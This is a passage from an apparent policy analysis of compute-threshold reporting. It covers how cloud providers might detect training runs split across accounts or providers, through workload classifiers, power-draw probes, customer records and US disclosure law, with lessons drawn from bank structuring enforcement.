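A provider that hosts one part of a divided run has to decide which of the customer's chip-hours to count. Suppose a company rents 10,000 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation, and uses 30% of that computing for training and the rest to run a chatbot. Its total is 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, above a threshold of 10^26, but its training uses only 3.75 × 10^25. If the provider counts everything, it reports a company whose training is below the threshold. If it counts only training, it has to know which work was training, and a developer trying to hide its training won't tell it.

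The alternative to trusting the customer is workload classification, which means telling from outside whether a job is training, inference or something else. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that the case for detecting split runs fails if customers can hide training from their providers. That slightly overstates the problem, because Seferis and Fist's screen flags large jobs whether or not they look like training. But a provider that can't recognise training has little besides its customers' word to go on when it reviews the flagged jobs.

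Until this year the evidence was limited. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads with ten different model designs, but noted that researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, and no systematic test against customers who disguise their work. Later studies have begun to fill both gaps.

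### Readings that chips already produce

In training, a chip runs text forwards through the model and then works backwards through it, while inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether this difference is visible in routine telemetry, the readings a chip produces about its own condition. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the job, and the readings contain none of the customer's code, data or model parameters. The study covered nine NVIDIA chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of its 1,404 runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations,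 video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

Their classifier, a random forest, combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Given 30 seconds of readings, it was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. When the researchers trained it on eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate, which suggests it can handle new hardware. But the ninth chip had run many of the same jobs as the others, so the test provides little evidence of how the classifier would do on unfamiliar kinds of work.

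When the researchers tried to mislead the classifier, it still recognised most of the AI training, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest attempts that were new to it.

A single fixed measurement, the ratio of calculations to memory traffic, did not reliably separate training from other work. Training tends to do a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it reads, but 101 of 286 non-training set-ups, chosen as difficult cases, had ratios within the range for training. A regulator therefore can't define training by a simple ratio. The classifier worked because it used changes in the readings over time.

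### Power draw measured from outside

Telemetry reaches the provider through software, so someone who controls that software could falsify it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They sampled the probe's output about ten million times a second.

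Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings. They recorded each of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 workloads unrelated to AI, ten times each. They then tested a classifier that sorts the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. On models it had not been trained on, its accuracy was 97% and its macro-averaged F1 score was 0.955.

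F1 combines precision, the share of recordings labelled as training that really are training, and recall, the share of all training recordings that the classifier finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. Macro-averaging means calculating F1 separately for each class and taking the plain average, so that a small class counts as much as a large one. This matters here because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training. A classifier that labelled every recording as training would be 54.8% accurate and have an F1 of 0.71 for training, but it would score zero for the other two classes, so its macro average would be 0.24.

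The result mostly held when the operator tried to mislead the classifier. In three of four tests, the classifier still detected at least 99% of training. In the fourth, it detected 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule. Misleading the classifier also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If the example run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP lost 28% of its speed, its cost would rise from $281–421 million to about $391–586 million.

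One weakness of the experiment is that during "inference" the models only processed prompts and never generated text, which a chatbot spends much of its time doing.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings, using the same type of chip and a much smaller model. The version trained to resist disguises mislabelled all lawful prompt processing as training. The ordinary version mislabelled only 2.4% of it, but completely missed one run of hidden training. A provider would therefore need to test even a classifier with a published accuracy of 97% on its own customers' work.

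### What 97% means when training is rare

Most of the recordings in both studies were of training, but large training runs are a small minority of jobs in a commercial data centre. For example, if a provider had 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were large training runs, a test that correctly classified 97% of the large training runs and 97% of the other jobs would flag 97 training runs. It would also wrongly flag 297 of the other 9,900 jobs.

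| Illustrative case | Jobs tested | Large training runs | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every job | 10,000 | 100 | 97 | 297 | 25% |
| Only large jobs | 300 | 100 | 97 | 6 | 94% |

With Rahman and Tajdari's measured error rates (first row), the provider would flag 99 real training runs and 303 other workloads, so about three out of four flags would be false alarms. F1 for training is only 0.39. The test is still 97% accurate, but a test that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

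The second row shows why a provider should sort jobs by size first. In the computing clusters studied in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), fewer than 7% of job requests were for more than eight chips. In one of them, jobs with at least 256 chips used more than 96% of chip time. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports a similar pattern on an 800-chip cluster used by one project. A filter set at 256 chips would discard nearly all the small jobs but keep every part of the example run, whether the developer divided it into five parts of 11,700 chips or a hundred parts of 585.

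The 94% figure is probably optimistic, because the lawful jobs left after such a filter are the ones most like training. Testing a job repeatedly would remove random errors, but it would not help with a large inference service that consistently resembles training.

### Checking a declaration

Kimpson's own method checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. An inspector records the current supplied to the chip during that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different, so it needs no examples of training. In tests on one chip, with 23.4 hours of recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training, including disguised training, but none of the disguises was designed to evade this particular monitor.

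The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. At the same rate, monitors on each of the 11,700 chips in one part of the example run would give the provider about 1,300 false alarms an hour.

An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, not that it was AI training. When the chip did undeclared non-AI computing of an ordinary kind, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Recordings made on a single day were a poor guide to other days, and the inspector has to make sure that the operator does only the declared work during recording. The method could suit a treaty under which a few data centres promise to run only particular models, but a cloud company whose customers change their software every week would find it very hard to use.

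### From one chip to a data centre

Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used one chip. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips. Training at that scale may be easier to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several chips was harder to hide than training on one, because the chips exchange data in a distinctive way. Nobody has yet shown that this holds across a large cluster.

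The closest evidence comes from a simulation of a whole data centre's electricity use in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Chips that train together all compute at the same time, then all pause to exchange updates, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. The paper's method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of simulated readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. However, other work with a similar cycle also triggers it, because it detects the rhythm.

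In that simulation, the main training run accounted for 90% of the data centre's peak AI power. One part of the example run would use only about 12% of the chips at a provider with 100,000 H100s, and other customers might be training at the same time. Even if the rhythm were still detectable, a meter on the building couldn't show which customer's job produced it.

Probes on individual chips avoid that confusion but require access to the hardware. A provider already has this access, though fitting and maintaining thousands of probes would take considerable work. A regulator that didn't trust the provider would have to enter the building and, as Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge, probably keep watch there continuously. For a domestic reporting law, I expect telemetry to be more practical, as long as the customer can't alter the readings.

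### Training that is mostly inference

The methods above rely on differences between training and inference, and those differences are shrinking. Reinforcement learning consists largely of the model writing practice answers, which is inference. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected measurements in which writing these answers took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time for each step. *SortedRL* (2026) notes that the speed of this writing depends mainly on how fast chips can read their memory, as in an ordinary chatbot service.

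Developers increasingly run the two parts of reinforcement learning, generating answers and updating the model, on separate machines at the same time, according to *ReFlow* (2026). A classifier that examined the machines generating answers could correctly label their work as inference and still miss that it was part of training. If a developer spent 4 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, 70% of it on generating answers, the provider would count only 1.2 × 10^25 as training, while SB 53 counts all of it. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among the kinds of training they tested.

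### Which computing to count

These results favour counting all of a customer's computing before classifying it, because disguising the work doesn't reduce the amount billed. Where there are no billing records, such as in a developer's own data centre, power readings might eventually provide an upper limit on how much computing was done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computation, of any type, could have taken place given a particular power record.

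Classification can then help check the customer's explanation. Heim and colleagues suggest a process in which large customers declare what they are running, the provider compares the declaration with an automatic classification, and staff follow up the doubtful cases. If the company with 10,000 H100s said that 70% of its computing went to a chatbot, the provider could check whether the readings broadly agreed.

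Some regulators may also want to question companies that only run chatbots, since *Beyond Training* argues for rules on inference in addition to controls on hardware and exports. But if a law covers only training, the provider should be able to close most of these cases quickly.

The run split across five providers would go unreported even with a perfect classifier, because each provider would correctly find an amount of training below the threshold. The classifier also wouldn't link five accounts at one provider, because power and temperature readings don't show who owns an account.

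## What providers know about related customers

A provider has to rely on its customer records to link two accounts to one developer. An authority looking for a run split among several providers would have to combine the records of all of them. How difficult that is depends on how many companies rent out enough chips to run a significant part of the training, and on how much they know about their customers.

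### How many companies could host a part

The examples so far have used NVIDIA's H100, but providers also rent out newer chips such as the GB300, which is about two and a half times as fast at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 GB300s would perform 10^26 operations in about 117 days, so a company with that many to rent could host a whole reportable run. The same run would take a little over three years on 1,000 GB300s, so a company of that size could realistically host only part of it.

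No researcher or official body appears to have published a count of providers by the size of cluster they can rent out. The nearest substitute is *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a survey of the market for GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm tracked 209 providers, up from 124 about a year earlier, including hyperscalers (the largest general cloud companies), neoclouds (newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips), marketplaces and government-backed projects. It rated 84 of them and considered only 37 good enough to recommend.

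The ratings measure quality and are a poor guide to capacity. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists 85 firms, but its analysts could not test 26 of them because, for example, they had sold out, had not launched or served only governments. That leaves 59 sellers. Not all of them have their own chips, since the market also includes brokers, platforms and aggregators, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*.

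Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Meta, which has no cloud business, rent out chips. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data centres in operation. Epoch AI names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda as other major neoclouds and thinks there are "at least dozens more".

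An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips. The whole example run, on 58,500 H100s, would therefore need about 82 megawatts, less than a tenth of CoreWeave's 850-megawatt capacity.

There is less evidence about providers below the top five. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) estimated what a cluster of 5,184 GB300s would cost at three types of provider, based on their experience with 16 named firms. That cluster would be slightly larger than one of the five parts in the example. The estimate suggests that clusters of this size are a normal product, though it doesn't show that all 16 firms have that many chips free.

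The last column of this table is a rough judgement from these sources, not a count.

| Share of the example run | H100s | GB300s | Power (with H100s) | Companies that could probably supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run in 100 days | 58,500 | 23,400 | 82 MW | 5 to 15 |
| One of five parallel parts | 11,700 | 4,680 | 16 MW | 10 to 25 |
| One of a hundred parallel parts | 585 | 234 | 0.8 MW | Several dozen |

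On the same reasoning, perhaps 10 to 20 companies could rent out 10,000 current chips, and several dozen could supply 1,000.

### Whether concentration makes monitoring easy

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training. That figure is plausible for the very largest runs, but probably too low for a run at twice the reporting threshold and clearly too low for the small parts of a split run.

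Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes the most optimistic view of concentration. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told the publication that fears about training across many data centres were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data centres for frontier training, even counting all of each company's sites. The article concludes that monitoring these companies is "fairly easy" because a government could track their chip purchases and nobody could build large data centres in secret.

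This argument works well for developers that want to build their own hidden capacity, but not for those that rent, because a record of who bought the chips doesn't show who is using them. To identify the users, the article relies on rental companies' own customer data and on a government programme for sharing information between the companies "to ensure that a malicious actor doesn't split their training across multiple companies". No such programme exists, and the easier part of the monitoring, tracking chip purchases, has little to do with splitting.

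The argument also depends on frontier runs getting bigger. The article cites predictions that by 2030 they will need five-gigawatt data centres, about 60 times the power of the example run. Very few companies will be able to supply even a fifth of that. But if the threshold stays at 10^26 operations, each year more companies can supply a fifth of a run just above it. Concentration among providers therefore makes a threshold harder to evade only if regulators keep raising it, or if they care only about the largest runs.

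Even 209 providers would be a manageable number for an authority to collect reports from. Their location is a bigger problem, because SemiAnalysis's list includes Telenor in Norway, Indosat in Indonesia, Naver in South Korea and Alibaba in China, and a US reporting rule would bind few of them directly.

### What the market does to the cost of splitting

According to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, large rental contracts are usually multi-year deals between two companies for tens to hundreds of megawatts, the largest covering about 100,000 chips. A 16-megawatt contract for one of the five parallel parts would be unusual in that market only because of its short duration.

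The compute for a fast sequential split would be much harder to buy. The developer would need 58,500 H100s at each provider for only 20 days, but the shortest fixed term on Nanos and colleagues' list of criteria is one month. If the developer had to pay for a full month at each of five providers, it would pay for 150 days instead of 100, and its bill would rise from $281–421 million to about $421–632 million. Few providers would also have that many chips idle between long contracts. Sequential splitting is technically the simplest method, but a developer would probably have to use smaller clusters and accept a slower run.

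Adding more providers also means using worse ones. In their 2026 cost model, Nanos and colleagues estimate that failures and restarts add about 21% to the cost of a large training cluster at a typical second-tier neocloud, compared with 6% at a top one. Even at the same price per chip-hour, the second-tier cluster costs about 15% more in total, which would add roughly $42–63 million to the example run.

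### What a provider has on file

No general US law requires cloud providers to verify who their customers are, as *Closing the Remote Access Loop* pointed out in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026. The article, by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described what providers know about large customers as "informal awareness". The November 2026 export rule has since given some data-centre operators a strong reason to check for customers in restricted countries, but it doesn't create a general duty to verify customers.

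Heim and colleagues note that providers still collect a good deal of customer information for their own purposes, such as billing and marketing. The amount varies with how the customer buys. The next table shows the usual pattern, though individual companies differ.

| Information | Large negotiated contract | Small self-service account | Purchase through a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Legal name and signatories | Name entered at sign-up | Reseller's name |
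| Payer | Company account, usually with a credit check | Payment card or similar | Reseller |
| People | Managers, technical contacts and named users | Often one email address | Mostly the reseller's staff |
| Chip-hours | Complete | Complete | Complete for the reseller, but perhaps not for each end customer |

A provider gets to know a large customer partly because big clusters are hard to set up. Nanos and colleagues assume that a customer renting 5,184 chips from a hyperscaler first needs a paid trial of about a month to tune the network, and that two engineers then spend a week of every month on network problems. The better neoclouds let customers talk directly to their engineers. The provider's and customer's staff are therefore likely to know each other by name, and the provider will probably have some idea what the cluster is for.

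A provider that commits $56–84 million of chips to one customer will want to know whether that customer can pay. A new subsidiary with no assets or revenue would normally need its parent's guarantee, so the provider would learn who the parent is.

None of this applies to a small account that a customer opens online. The provider knows exactly how many chip-hours the account used, but may have false information about the person behind it. One hundredth of the example run would cost $2.8–4.2 million. That is too large for most self-service accounts and would probably involve a salesperson, so it falls somewhere between the first two columns.

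When a provider sells through a reseller, the reseller holds the records of who the end customers are. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds and rents them to its own customers. The neocloud's customer is Microsoft, so only Microsoft knows who is training on those chips. A provider can get this information by requiring its resellers to keep records of end customers and produce them on request, as the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule would have required for foreign resellers.

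*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes compute provisioning audits, which would use these business records as a regulatory check. Cloud providers would add up the FLOP they had allocated to each customer from billing records, usage figures and logs of cluster use. Because the audits are fairly intrusive, they could cover only customers in high-risk countries who exceed a set number of chip-hours per quarter. One of the five parts would use about 25 million chip-hours a quarter, so it would exceed almost any limit. According to the proposal, providers would probably also need a platform for sharing information.

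### Why some affiliates are easier to link

If two subsidiaries share a bank account or an engineer, the provider can find the match by searching its own database, without knowing who owns them.

If related customers have separate bank accounts and staff, they are linked through their common parent, and the provider's files show that link only if the provider asked about ownership and got a true answer.

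Firms with separate owners may be linked only by an agreement to train a model together, and that agreement would not appear in any payment record or ownership register.

The people responsible for a frontier model need to follow its progress, fix problems and decide when to change settings, and they can't easily do this if five firms must appear unrelated. The more closely the firms cooperate, the more likely the same people are to appear at several providers. This is probably the best practical reason to expect that records of named users and technical contacts would help identify related customers.

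A match is only a reason to ask questions, because a holding company may pay the computing bills of several independent businesses, and a university those of dozens of unrelated laboratories.

If two subsidiaries that share a bank account use different providers, the account appears in two databases that nobody has compared.

### What US law lets a provider disclose

Comparing databases may fall under the general ban on giving customer records to the government. That ban comes mainly from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that offer storage or processing services to the public. Renting out chips seems to fit that description. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer hopes to loosen the ban.

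Under the Act's exceptions, a company may give the government customer records if the customer consents, if the company believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, or if disclosure is necessary to protect the company's own rights or property. The last exception applies when a customer has cheated the provider, but it doesn't clearly apply when a customer pays its bills and uses the provider for a fifth of a training run.

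The government can also use a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address, dates of service and source of payment, or a court order to obtain more detailed records. An authority that already suspected five companies could find out whether the same account was paying for all of them. But it would first need a reason to look at those five, and the providers could not voluntarily give it that reason.

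The Act allows a company to disclose customer records, though not the contents of a customer's files, to anyone other than a government body. Under the Act, a provider may tell a competitor that a customer has rented 11,700 chips, but may not volunteer this to the Commerce Department. Confidentiality clauses in the customer's contract may still prevent the provider from telling a competitor, and antitrust law limits what competitors can tell each other about customers and sales.

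Congress could write an exception to the prohibition into any law that requires providers to report. The Cloud Security Act would permit voluntary reports, but only about customers associated with US adversaries. Without new legislation, providers could require customers to consent to reports before renting more than a certain number of chips. Large customers might object, and a provider that was alone in requiring consent could lose business, so the requirement would work best if all the major providers adopted it. The prohibition would probably not cover regional totals that identify no customer.

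### Accounts used to copy a model

On 23 February 2026, the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using false accounts to copy abilities from its model Claude through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 per account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought it through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

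Anthropic linked the accounts using its own records. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise, but details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior employees. In some cases, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their platforms. A compute provider could also check whether accounts share a payer or are used by employees of the same company.

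Anthropic doesn't say when the campaigns began, so it is unknown how long they ran before being detected. It detected MiniMax's campaign, the largest at over 13 million exchanges, before MiniMax released the model it was training. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and campaigns for stricter export controls. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had publicly responded.

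The case gives reason to think that related accounts can be linked, but a compute provider would have less evidence to use. Anthropic could see thousands of nearly identical prompts from different accounts, while a provider that respects its customers' privacy sees only chip-hours and technical readings. But a compute provider would need to compare only a few hundred large customers, rather than search through an enormous number of small ones.

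### The cryptocurrency miner with five accounts

Charles Parks obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers between January and August 2021 without paying for it. He used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. According to the US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, he opened accounts under various personal names, email addresses and companies, including MultiMillionaire LLC.

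The indictment doesn't name the providers, but DCD, a data centre trade publication, concluded from their descriptions that they were probably Amazon and Microsoft. The first lost $2.5 million and the second more than $969,000. The Record reported that Parks allegedly had five accounts at one of them, and twice began using a new account within a day of the provider suspending the previous one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity".

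The providers asked Parks questions. He told one that he was building an online education company that would serve 10,000 students at once, and it gave him access to more computing. This suggests that asking customers questions has limited value if nobody checks the answers.

His unpaid bills led at least one provider to suspend accounts while the scheme was still going on. The justice system took much longer. The US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) dates his arrest to April 2024, two years and eight months after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. If a training run had taken place over the same eight months, the developer would have had the finished model for more than two and a half years before anyone was arrested. (Parks also structured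 some of his money transfers to avoid bank reports.)

The fraud was worth about 1% of the cost of the example run. One man used invented businesses to get that much computing despite the checks of two of the world's largest technology companies. But he attracted attention because he didn't pay, whereas a developer that wanted to keep its clusters running would pay.

### Shenzhen University's account

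In 2024 Reuters journalists read more than 50 Chinese tender documents from the previous year and found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon's cloud, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries (Reuters, in the Taipei Times, 2024).

One buyer, Shenzhen University, spent 200,000 yuan ($27,996) on an Amazon account with access to A100 and H100 chips, according to a Reuters report quoted by OODA Loop. It bought the account from Yunda Technology. Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws, and Reuters pointed out that renting such chips did not break the rules then in force.

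The purchase became public when Reuters reported it in August, about five months after the March tender document. Reuters could find it because the university published its purchases, and there is no indication that Amazon or the reseller found anything unusual. An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that the case came to light only because journalists went through those documents. Journalists could not find a private company's purchase this way, because the company would not have published a tender.

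At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, $27,996 would pay for at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the US threshold. The case is evidence that a reseller can keep a provider from knowing who its real customer is, but Amazon would have had little reason to investigate such a small account even if it had known the buyer's name.

### Whether anyone has divided a frontier run

None of these cases is a divided training run, and there appears to be no public record of a developer splitting a frontier run to avoid a report. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the three cases became public through shared payment details, unpaid bills and a published tender, and customers who left no such trace could have gone unnoticed. Developers have also had little reporting to avoid by splitting runs, since American providers have had no duty to report such customers, and splitting doesn't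 change what a developer itself must report.

Large developers already use several providers openly. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Anthropic has since announced a computing deal with SpaceX. Both developers use rented chips to train models, run chatbots and do research, and the published agreements don't specify which chips are used for what. If either developer trained a single model at three providers, its contracts would look much the same as they do now.

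## What banks' experience shows about enforcement and shared records

No authority has yet enforced a rule against splitting a training run. However, the long US record of cash reports and structuring cases gives some idea of how often such rules uncover evasion and how often they catch people who have done nothing else wrong.

### What the number of reports can show

US financial institutions filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The suspicious activity reports cover every kind of suspected crime, including structuring, fraud and terrorism.

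Neither number shows whether the ban on structuring works. A currency transaction report usually concerns someone who didn't split a transaction, and a successful split produces no report. The number of reports of suspected structuring depends on how closely banks look as well as on what customers do. Suppose 100 customers of a bank split their deposits one year and the bank notices 20 of them. The next year only 50 do so, but the bank has better software and notices 30, so reports rise by half even though structuring has fallen by half.

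Inflation also increases the number of reports banks must file. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that filings rose by about 62% between 2002 and 2023. The $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation. That adjustment would have removed at least 90% of the reports filed each year since 2014. A fixed compute threshold would similarly cover more training runs over time, because each generation of chips makes 10^26 operations cheaper.

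Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to look at only about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The rest aren't necessarily useless, since nobody can know in advance which names will matter. Two-thirds of the investigations that the criminal branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in 2025 had a main subject who appeared in a currency transaction report. But by FinCEN's figures, only about 12% of the branch's investigations started from a bank's report of any kind, and nine in ten of those started from a report of suspicious activity, so currency transaction reports prompted only about 1% of its cases.

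If compute reporting works the same way, a register of large customers will mostly help an authority that already has a developer's name. The name would have to come from a suspicious provider, an employee or a rival.

GAO also found that banks disagree about how to apply the aggregation rule. One large bank records who makes a deposit of $500 or more, in case that person returns later in the day, while three others do so only above $10,000. Another bank had seen reports with more than 750 parties, and some investigators said very large combined reports made it harder to trace the money. A compute report should therefore list the chip-hours and dates for each account as well as the total, or the authority can't tell whether the parts belong together.

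Banks have filed currency transaction reports for more than fifty years, but FinCEN still has no goals or measures specifically for how useful those reports are. In another review, GAO recommended that the Department of Justice work out how to produce government-wide data on what investigations achieve. A compute regulator could avoid this gap by recording from the first year what each report led to.

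### Amounts just below a threshold

Economists can detect avoidance more directly with a bunching study. They plot the number of transactions or firms of each size and fit a smooth curve to the sizes well away from the threshold. If the number just below the threshold is far above the curve and the number just above it is below the curve, some people have probably changed their behaviour to avoid crossing it. The excess just below the threshold gives an estimate of how many.

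Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez used this method in *Under the Radar* (2018) to study Spanish companies, which face closer tax monitoring once their revenue passes €6 million. They found that clearly more firms than expected reported revenue just below that amount. The excess was larger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail, which suggests that firms are more likely to avoid monitoring when it would reveal more about them.

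Tax returns suit such a study because firms on both sides of the threshold file them. Currency transaction reports cover only amounts above the reporting threshold, so a researcher would need the banks' own records of smaller deposits. People also often deposit round amounts such as $9,000 or $9,500 without trying to avoid a report, which complicates the analysis.

The method would be of little use for compute because there are too few large customers for a smooth curve to be informative. If 30 customers had totals spread evenly between 50% and 150% of a threshold, about three would fall between 90% and 100% of it by chance, and six or more would do so about 7% of the time. The parts of a split run also need not be close to the threshold.

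### Seizing money because of a pattern

Until October 2014, the IRS often seized money from bank accounts on suspicion of structuring. It used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's official watchdog, reviewed these seizures in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017).

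The auditors randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations in which the IRS had seized assets this way, mainly for structuring, between 2012 and 2014. They dropped five that didn't fit, and couldn't determine the source of the money in another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278 cases, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any crime besides structuring. Most of the owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations.

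The IRS established tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000.

Agents generally used the pattern of transactions to obtain a warrant and interviewed the owner only after taking the money. In 54 investigations the owner offered a realistic defence or explanation, but in 43 of these the auditors found no evidence that the agents had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners took the case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

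The 91% figure covers only civil seizures based mainly on structuring. It leaves out many drug dealers and launderers whom prosecutors pursued under other laws, so it doesn't show that nearly everyone who structures deposits is otherwise honest. The IRS also seldom referred these cases for a tax audit, so some tax evasion may have gone unnoticed. Many of the owners may well have split their deposits to avoid reports, which is an offence whatever the source of the money, as the head of the IRS's criminal branch pointed out in a reply quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*.

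He had already changed the policy by then. In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing money for structuring alone unless it came from an illegal source or the circumstances were exceptional, and the number of investigations with such seizures fell from 171 that year to 22 the next. Some members of Congress wanted a firmer guarantee. Money Laundering Watch (2017) reported in April 2017 that the RESPECT Act, a bipartisan bill to limit these forfeitures, had been reintroduced, and Congress included its main provisions in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. Structuring remains a crime even when the money was legally earned, but the IRS may now seize structured money only if it has an illegal source or if the owner split it to hide another crime. The owner is also entitled to a prompt court hearing.

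### What this means for a compute offence

Training a large model is legal, so almost every developer accused of splitting a run would be like the restaurant owner with clean money. Copying the 2019 limit would therefore leave a regulator with little to enforce, since few splits would involve another crime.

Supporters of a compute offence could reply that the two kinds of report have different purposes. Police use cash reports to find other crimes, whereas governments use compute reports to learn about potentially dangerous models while there is still time to examine them. On this view, preventing the report is itself the harm. I find this persuasive when a developer deliberately hides a run above the threshold, but it doesn't help an investigator tell that developer from one that chose five providers for their prices.

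A sensible compromise would keep the offence but let the authority do no more on the basis of a pattern alone than demand an immediate explanation. It should need evidence of purpose before fining anyone or ordering a provider to suspend an account. Mistakenly suspending one 11,700-chip account for 30 days would idle chips that rent for about $17–25 million over that time, and in a parallel run it could also hold up the other four sites.

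Fines should also go to the general budget. State and local agencies that helped with the IRS seizures could request up to 80% of what the government kept, which gave them a reason to prefer quick cases against people unlikely to fight back.

### Sharing suspicions about one customer

Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets banks tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorism. A bank must first register with FinCEN and check that the other bank has registered too. In return, the law protects both from lawsuits over the disclosure, including claims that they broke a contract with the customer.

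In 2025, more than 7,200 institutions had registered to share information. According to FinCEN, fewer than a quarter of that number mentioned such an exchange in a suspicious activity report, and the roughly 65,480 reports that did so were about 1.4% of the total. More sharing takes place than the reports show, because an exchange may persuade a bank that there is nothing to report. Still, most banks do not routinely mention sharing in their reports, even though they have a legal right to share.

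FinCEN can also start the search itself under section 314(a) of the same Act. Investigators with credible evidence of laundering or terrorism can have FinCEN send a suspect's name to banks across the country, which then check their accounts. In 2025, it sent 6,883 names to nearly 14,000 institutions and received 64,259 matches, an average of more than nine per name.

Singapore has gone further by building a shared platform called COSMIC, which its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, launched with six large banks in April 2024. A bank can ask another about a customer, volunteer information or post a warning that all six can see. The law allows this only if the customer shows enough warning signs of certain serious risks, including the misuse of shell companies, and it protects banks that share carefully and in good faith. Sharing is voluntary for now, but the authority plans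 to make it compulsory in the riskier cases.

All three systems depend on someone becoming suspicious first. This makes them easier to defend on privacy grounds but much less useful against a divided training run, because each provider may see only a large customer that pays its bills. The table gives my assessment of how compute versions of these systems, and a full pool of customer records, would deal with the five-provider run.

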